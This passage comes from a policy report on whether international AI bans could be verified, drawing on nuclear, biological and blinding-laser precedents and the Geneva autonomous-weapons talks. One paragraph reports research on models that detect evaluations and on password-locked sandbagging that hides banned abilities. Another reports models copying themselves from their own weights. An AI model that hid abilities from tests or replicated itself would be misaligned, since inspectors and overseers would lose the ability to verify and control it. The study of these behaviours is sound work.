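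The physical evidence is consistent with both accounts. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (JIIA, 2026) reports that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR put the events at only 3 to 15 tonnes. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an American scientific review which found that decoupling in hard rock reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. Multiplying the two ranges gives a possible explosion of 60 to 600 tonnes, which fits the American claim that China was preparing tests in the hundreds of tonnes. But earthquakes can produce similar signals, and the coordinates Floyd gave lie more than 100 kilometres from the test site. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States has since exploded conventional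 charges in a tunnel to learn what a decoupled test looks like.

Political commitment to the test ban has weakened. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 Trump ordered nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, and within days Putin told his agencies to study preparations for Russian tests. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) notes that the United States then cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief was still warning against a resumption, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

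### Blinding lasers

Protocol IV requires no declarations and provides no inspectors or procedure for investigating complaints. There is no confirmed case of an army using a purpose-built blinding laser in battle since states adopted the protocol. China, which had marketed a portable one in 1995, later stopped making it. This is a good record, but the evidence for it is thin because nobody is responsible for collecting it.

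When injuries do occur, they are hard to classify. In 2018 the United States said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, which China denied. Even if the American account was right, doctors could establish only that a laser had hurt the men, and whether the protocol bans a laser depends on what it was designed to do.

### What is there to see in AI?

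Violations of the weapons bans came to light at very different speeds.

| Case | What gave it away | Time until exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | Anthrax victims, then defectors | 17 years from ratification to Russia's admission |
| Khan Shaykhun sarin attack | Victims and chemical samples | Under seven months to a finding against Syria |
| Salisbury poisoning | Victims | Eight days until Britain named the agent |
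| North Korean nuclear tests | Seismic waves | Hours |
| Alleged Chinese test of 2020 | Two faint tremors | Unresolved after six years |

Large AI training runs, like the North Korean tests, are physically conspicuous. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 of them for nearly four months. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw around 14 megawatts, about as much as 11,000 American homes. The research group Epoch AI already identifies large AI data centres from satellite images and building permits.

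The limit that Scher and colleagues propose, 10^24 operations, is much harder to police. A hundred H100s could reach it in the same four months while drawing about as much power as a supermarket. The chips don't have to be in one building either. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The model was trained on a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the training took 6 × 10^22 operations, well above the level at which Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin. Lowering a compute threshold therefore has the same drawback as lowering the limit on nuclear tests to zero, because it prohibits more but leaves a wider range of violations that nobody can detect.

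Violations are even harder to detect after training. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about two weeks someone had put them on a file-sharing network, from which nobody could recall them. A person with a copy of a model's weights needs a server or two to run it, and their queries stay inside the building. The first outside sign of misuse may be a victim, as in Salisbury, and there would be no victim if a system had acquired a forbidden ability but nobody had used it.

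Inspectors could test a model for a banned ability, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for humans. A government or company can also train a model to fail a test, even if it would not otherwise do so. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide dangerous knowledge unless the user supplied a password.

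Inspectors can sometimes recover an ability that a model has been trained to hide. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that a little further training on good examples often restored the hidden ability. But an inspector needs access to the weights or to a training service to do this, and a developer will be reluctant to give a foreign official the weights, its most valuable secret. A test that finds a banned ability is strong evidence of a violation, but a negative result is much weaker evidence of compliance.

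No AI measure could match the destruction of a chemical stockpile. Once a tonne of sarin is burned, replacing it takes precursors, equipment and time. If a company deletes a model in front of inspectors, they can't know whether another copy exists, and the company still has the data and methods to train it again. Lena Trabucco writes for the Hoover Institution that inspectors could count chemical stockpiles, but algorithms leave few physical traces. Destroying chips would be a closer match, since they are hard to make and easy to count. But the same chips run hospital software and weather forecasts, so governments would be giving up civilian uses as well.

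### Proposals for verifying an AI treaty

Most proposals therefore begin with the chips. Scher and colleagues want owners to move any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s into a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor its use. These facilities would be similar to the CWC's declared sites, and an unexplained surplus of chips could suggest a violation, as Iraq's unexplained growth medium did.

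An inventory of AI chips would first have to account for those already missing. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s working together at full speed, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about eight days. In practice the chips are spread among many buyers, and a smuggler who can move crates of chips may not be able to assemble a working supercomputer.

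Some tools for tracking chips exist. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with the company's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. A cheat can add delay to make a chip seem further away, but not closer. Nvidia made the software optional, but a treaty would need a tool that owners could not remove or fool.

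Finding a chip doesn't reveal what it is computing. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested a way to check a developer's account of a training run. The developer hands over the data and a series of snapshots of the model. The verifier repeats parts of the training to see whether one snapshot leads to the next, and checks whether the model has memorised the data it supposedly just saw. The method caught every attack then known from earlier research, but the tests used language models thousands of times smaller than today's largest. The method also applies only to runs the developer has declared.

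*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, is the most detailed plan for combining such tools. They propose six largely independent layers, all of which a cheat would have to defeat: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, including whistleblower programmes. They acknowledge that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. The plan covers work on thousands of advanced chips, but not small runs.

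The layers that rely on people have the best historical record. Insiders exposed Biopreparat, and an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. A large AI project also needs many skilled staff, some of whom will have friends abroad and doubts about the work. But Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees and stayed secret for about fifteen years, and AI changes a great deal in much less time than that.

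### Is an unverified ban worthless?

If no available verification system can detect small training runs or copied model weights, any AI ban will rest partly on trust, as the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) does. Critics of bans that rest on trust say that dishonest states keep their weapons programmes while honest ones disarm, and the Soviet programme is their best evidence. The Soviet Union expanded it after ratifying the BWC, when the United States had already given up biological weapons. South Africa joined in 1975 and then ran a secret programme in the 1980s and early 1990s. The US government has recently assessed that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes.

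There is also evidence in the BWC's favor. No government now admits to having biological weapons, and nearly all have accepted a legal duty not to make them. Secrecy limits even a state that cheats, because it can't openly train its army with such weapons or threaten anyone with a weapon it denies having. It is hard to say how much of this restraint the BWC caused, since many parties never wanted such weapons. The record suggests that an unverified ban can reinforce the restraint of states that are already willing to comply, but does little to stop a state determined to cheat. Such a ban is worth having if each extra violator adds a little to the danger, but worth much less if, as some people believe, a single secret superintelligence could be fatal.

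An unverified ban also leaves an innocent state unable to clear itself. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. The Council voted the request down, with only Russia and China in favour. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to settle the matter. Under an unverified AI ban, a government that had stopped training large models would have the same problem if a rival accused it of hiding one.

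## Why states accept bans: comparative studies and the autonomous weapons talks

A ban's prospects depend largely on why governments would give up the weapon. Scholars have looked for those reasons in past attempts to ban weapons, from crossbows to landmines. Since 2013, diplomats in Geneva have also been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. These talks are the closest existing case to a direct test of whether states will ban an AI technology.

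### Blinding lasers as a model

In November 2015, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* offered Protocol IV, which bans blinding laser weapons, as a model for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. It found much the same concerns in both debates. Delegates in 1995 heard that blinding lasers would offend the public conscience, endanger civilians and soon reach terrorists, since each would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Some feared that a ban would hamper useful lasers. States adopted the protocol anyway, and lasers were still used to guide missiles and correct eyesight. The paper argued that a ban on autonomous weapons likewise need not affect self-driving cars.

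In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) replied that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons have little in common. She combined her own historical study with a similar one by Sean Watts and identified twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. It helps if the weapon is ineffective, armies have other ways to do the same job, the weapon resembles familiar ones, states have already regulated it or something like it, it is unlikely to disrupt society or warfare, and no army has yet built it into its forces. It also helps if the weapon causes needless suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, and is notorious enough to rouse campaigners. The remaining conditions are that states are committed to the ban, the ban is clear and narrow, and others can identify violations.

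Crootof found that only one of the twelve conditions, the engagement of civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Such weapons can be accurate, react faster than people and go where people would die. Nobody had agreed on what separates a "fully" autonomous weapon from the systems armies already used. Blinding lasers met most of the conditions. States knew what they were giving up, and they kept lasers that temporarily dazzle an enemy and even lasers that kill, a distinction she calls "morally bizarre".

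Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this objection. It accepted that autonomous weapons might transform warfare in a way that blinding lasers would not have, but argued that this difference made a ban "even more pressing". Crootof answered that Human Rights Watch had not considered how the difference would affect states' willingness to give up the weapons.

A simple model shows why both can be right. Two rival states each decide whether to build a weapon. If neither builds it, each gets zero. If both build it, each loses *h*. If only one builds it, that state gains *a* and the other loses *v*. Both are better off with a ban than with a race whenever *h* is above zero, and a revolutionary weapon makes *h* larger, which supports Human Rights Watch. But if *a* is above zero and *v* is larger than *h*, each state does better by building the weapon whatever its rival does, and a revolutionary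 weapon makes *a* and *v* larger too. So an urgent need for a ban is not evidence that states will accept one. For them to accept it, something has to reduce the gain from building alone or the fear of being the only state without the weapon.

One reason states accepted a ban on blinding lasers was the prospect that the weapons would spread. In 1991, the Red Cross convened experts who predicted that developed countries would have these weapons to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch says this reasoning helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had them.

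### Giving up weapons that work

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reduce the list of conditions to desirability and feasibility. Arms control is desirable to a state if a weapon's horror outweighs its military value. It is feasible if states can draw a clear line, keep to it, check each other's compliance and bring in every country that matters. They consider military value the most important factor. States have banned poison gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are more horrible, because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective.

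It would be easy to conclude that states give up only useless weapons. Two American decisions suggest otherwise.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had indicated that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas, so the weapons probably worked. But germs take days to make soldiers ill, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, also warned that germ weapons could give many poorer states a cheap means of mass killing. Control was another worry. A UN report that year, cited in Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), called controllability "a most important consideration" in using chemical and biological agents as weapons and noted that their spread depends on the weather. Nixon spoke of "potentially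 uncontrollable consequences".

The US reversal on blinding lasers was more abrupt. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) reports that the United States had worked on laser weapons for two decades and by some estimates spent more than $400 million on them. Military studies called them "highly effective force multipliers". The army took two vehicle-mounted systems to the 1991 Gulf War, though it never fully fielded any. On 31 August 1995 it ordered 50 portable laser weapons, the first of about 2,500 it planned to buy, and 25 training units for a total of $16.8 million. The next day the Pentagon announced that it would prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. It cancelled the programme on 5 October, eight days before states adopted Protocol IV.

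The Pentagon had reasons to want such a ban. Its planners believed that Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria were interested in turning commercial lasers into weapons, and the Marine Corps worried about its own men, whose binoculars would concentrate a laser beam on the eye. American negotiators also made sure that the protocol did not restrict their rangefinders and targeting lasers. Peters, who attended the talks for Human Rights Watch, adds that the Americans helped narrow the protocol against the wishes of some NATO allies.

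Both weapons had some military value, but the United States gave them up because it had other means of doing the same job, and because their spread would have helped weaker opponents more than it helped American forces. Its decisions depended on how much each weapon added to the rest of its arsenal. On this reading, a ban on frontier AI looks difficult, since a government that gives up the most capable general-purpose models has no close substitute for them. The expected spread of the technology favours a ban only if governments expect a lead to be temporary. If they think the first to build superintelligence will keep its advantage, the argument that worked for lasers fails.

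In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Scharre and Lamberth find that total bans hold up better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing cities. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. Scharre and Lamberth conclude from this that a rule is hard to keep if states can easily break it by accident. A ban on self-replicating AI systems would be easy to break by accident, because developers may discover only after training that a system can replicate itself.

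Another weakness of pre-emptive bans is that their drafters have to guess how the technology will develop. The 1899 Hague declaration on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany technically complied when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend basing such bans on a weapon's intended use, as Protocol IV does, and avoiding technical details that may change. Drafters of AI red lines can't easily follow this advice, because a rule about intentions would miss dangers that nobody intended, and a compute threshold is itself a technical detail.

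Lamberth and Scharre list several successful pre-emptive bans besides the one on blinding lasers, including those on military bases in Antarctica, nuclear weapons in space or on the seabed, and using the environment as a weapon. They also include biological weapons, a questionable example because Japan had already used plague as a weapon. Most of the others cover places or methods that offered armies little at the time, so they show that states will agree early to give up something they hardly want.

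AI is also harder to define than a laser. Soldiers could understand "no gas", but Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. They still think states could ban particular military uses. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, goes further and calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap, when the real competition is over computing power, chip factories and talent. This is a good objection to counting AI systems but a weaker one to the proposed limits on training, because those limits apply to computing power and chips can be counted.

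### Two red lines against the twelve conditions

Crootof's list of conditions gives very different results for two of the example bans in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, one on models that help people make biological weapons and the other on self-replicating systems. In the table, "for" means that the condition makes the ban more likely to succeed.

| Condition | Help with biological weapons | Self-replicating systems |
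|---|---|---|
| Weapon is ineffective | For: most states see little use in germ weapons | Against: the same computer skills make agents valuable |
| Other means exist | For: a model can assist medicine and refuse weapons work | Mixed: people can start copies themselves, but more slowly |
| Not novel | Mixed: germ weapons are familiar, AI's contribution less so | Mixed: computer worms are familiar, self-copying agents are not |
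| Regulated before | For: the BWC bans the weapons | Against: no arms treaty covers copying |
| Unlikely to disrupt | Against: an epidemic could reach every country | Against: copies could spread beyond anyone's control |
| Not yet in armed forces | For: no army openly relies on germ weapons | Mixed: armies use general models, though not for this |
| Causes needless suffering | For: disease does | Irrelevant: copying injures nobody by itself |
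| Indiscriminate | For: contagious germs infect anyone | Mixed: copies may reach anyone's computers |
| Notorious | For: campaigners are active | For: campaigners are active |
| States are committed | Mixed: they have renounced the weapons, not the models | Against: no treaty talks have begun |
| Ban is clear and narrow | Against: textbooks also help | Against: the ability varies with the security around a model |
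| Violations are identifiable | Mixed: outsiders can test a public model, not a private copy | Against: tests can miss the ability |

Seven conditions favour the ban on help with biological weapons, and two count against it. Only one condition favours the ban on self-replicating systems, the same one that Crootof found for autonomous weapons.

The first result depends largely on the BWC, since several of the favourable answers describe germ weapons, which states have already renounced. It also depends on how the rule is worded. A rule that models must refuse to help places little burden on a developer, but a rule against models *able* to help would cover the knowledge of biology that makes them useful for drug research, and the first two answers would change.

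Existing models make the difference between these rules more important. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. The leading companies thus already treat refusal as their responsibility. A treaty could make that practice compulsory, whereas a ban on the underlying ability would force them to withdraw products.

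Self-replication is no longer hypothetical either. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two openly available models, given suitable software tools and access to their own weights, produced working copies of themselves, one in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. Britain's AI Security Institute found in April 2025 that the best models could complete many of the individual steps, such as renting servers, but struggled with identity checks and keeping copies running. Both results predate today's models, which are far better at computer work. A ban on self-replication could therefore not be pre-emptive in the way Protocol IV was.

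The list deserves some caution as a predictor. It draws on bans whose outcomes were already known, and hindsight can affect both the choice of conditions and the judgment of whether a ban met them. For example, people may call a weapon ineffective partly because armies stopped developing it after the ban. The conditions also overlap and have no weights. Crootof counts seven factors in Watts's study, while Scharre and Lamberth count six, so even the number depends on how one divides them. With twelve conditions and few clear cases, especially of pre-emptive bans, some combination of conditions fits almost any outcome.

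The condition about disruption also fits AI poorly. It is based on the assumption that states want disruptive weapons because they give their owners power over others. But an epidemic or an AI system that nobody controls could harm whoever created it as much as anyone else. If so, the prospect of disruption gives states a reason to agree to a ban.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

Crootof's forecast for autonomous weapons, at least, predates the outcome. Parties to the CCW, the framework treaty that includes Protocol IV, took up the subject in 2013. They held informal expert meetings, then convened a formal expert group from 2017, which agreed on non-binding principles in 2019. By 2020, Human Rights Watch had counted eight meetings since 2014, with more than 100 countries attending. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 166 to 3 for further consultations.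 UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations to start by 2026.

At the CCW review conference that opened on 16 November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states proposed talks on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98 supporters by the campaign's own count, and the convention has 128 parties. But The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and the CCW decides by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

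Magnus Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposal was weakened. His account is detailed but partisan, since his organisation, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. Most states began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain, and then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained a promise to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

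The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that the verb had changed. He said the next two years should establish which weapons states can forbid under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling the result a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty. States have until 2028 to work out an accord, but they have not promised to make it binding.

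The consensus rule that campaigners blame did give Russia its veto, but states adopted Protocol IV under the same rule in 1995, and in 2003 they adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions left behind after wars. States reached consensus on blinding lasers because the United States had changed its position six weeks earlier. In 2026, neither the United States nor Russia had changed its position on autonomous weapons. The majority could now write a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997 after the CCW had failed to agree on one, but such a treaty would probably bind few of the countries that build the most advanced systems.

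Delay has made agreement harder because every year of talks has given armed forces more to lose from a ban. In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. By November 2026, according to The Straits Times, armies had used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to choose and strike targets on their own had been used in combat in a few places, though not widely.

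The outcome fits Crootof's forecast, but it is a single case, and the war in Ukraine might have blocked agreement even on a much less useful weapon. Autonomous weapons are also not representative of AI in general. They have an obvious military use, which a model that escapes its developer's control does not. But a limit on frontier AI would affect hospitals, banks and software companies as well as armed forces, so many more people would have a reason to resist it. Talks that take thirteen years to agree on wording would also be far too slow for AI, because the leading laboratories can change global security faster than states can design regulations, as Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*.

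### Shared danger and parity

In answer to the problem of military value, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both powers. In the model above, this would be true if a state that built superintelligence on its own were likely to be destroyed by it. The gain *a* would then be negative, and neither state would benefit from cheating on a rival that held back. Each would still need assurance that the other was holding back, but restraint would no longer be a sacrifice.

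Much therefore depends on whether governments believe they could control a superintelligence. A government that does will expect an enormous gain where others expect ruin, and a rival that suspects it of thinking this way has reason to race. NIPP already voices this suspicion, arguing that China gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. When they judged germ weapons hard to control, Nixon's officials could draw on trials and long experience of disease, but nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence.

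RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), an opinion piece, cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles in the 1970s. It argues that the talks did not require trust, only a shared recognition that having no agreement was more dangerous than having an imperfect one. But the two sides also had roughly comparable forces. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* observes that some strategic arms treaties rest partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race that might produce a lasting monopoly may lack that basis. Salib (2026) similarly argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get an agreement.

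The recent history of nuclear arms control supports them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists among the obstacles to extending it Russia's war in Ukraine and American worry that China's growing arsenal had made the forces allowed under a two-country treaty insufficient.

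States have agreed to multilateral bans without parity in weapons. The parties to the BWC, the CWC and Protocol IV had very different arsenals, and many had nothing to give up. These treaties set the same limit of zero for every party, which closed the gap between them. Parity matters much more for SALT and New START because a treaty that caps weapons preserves whatever gap exists when it takes effect.

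The nuclear test bans have the same drawback as a cap, because states with tested designs keep their advantage. India refused to sign the comprehensive treaty in 1996, complaining that it let the nuclear powers keep and improve their arsenals. China kept testing until 29 July of that year and signed in September. A government behind in AI would likewise have good reason to finish its own large training runs before signing a limit on them.
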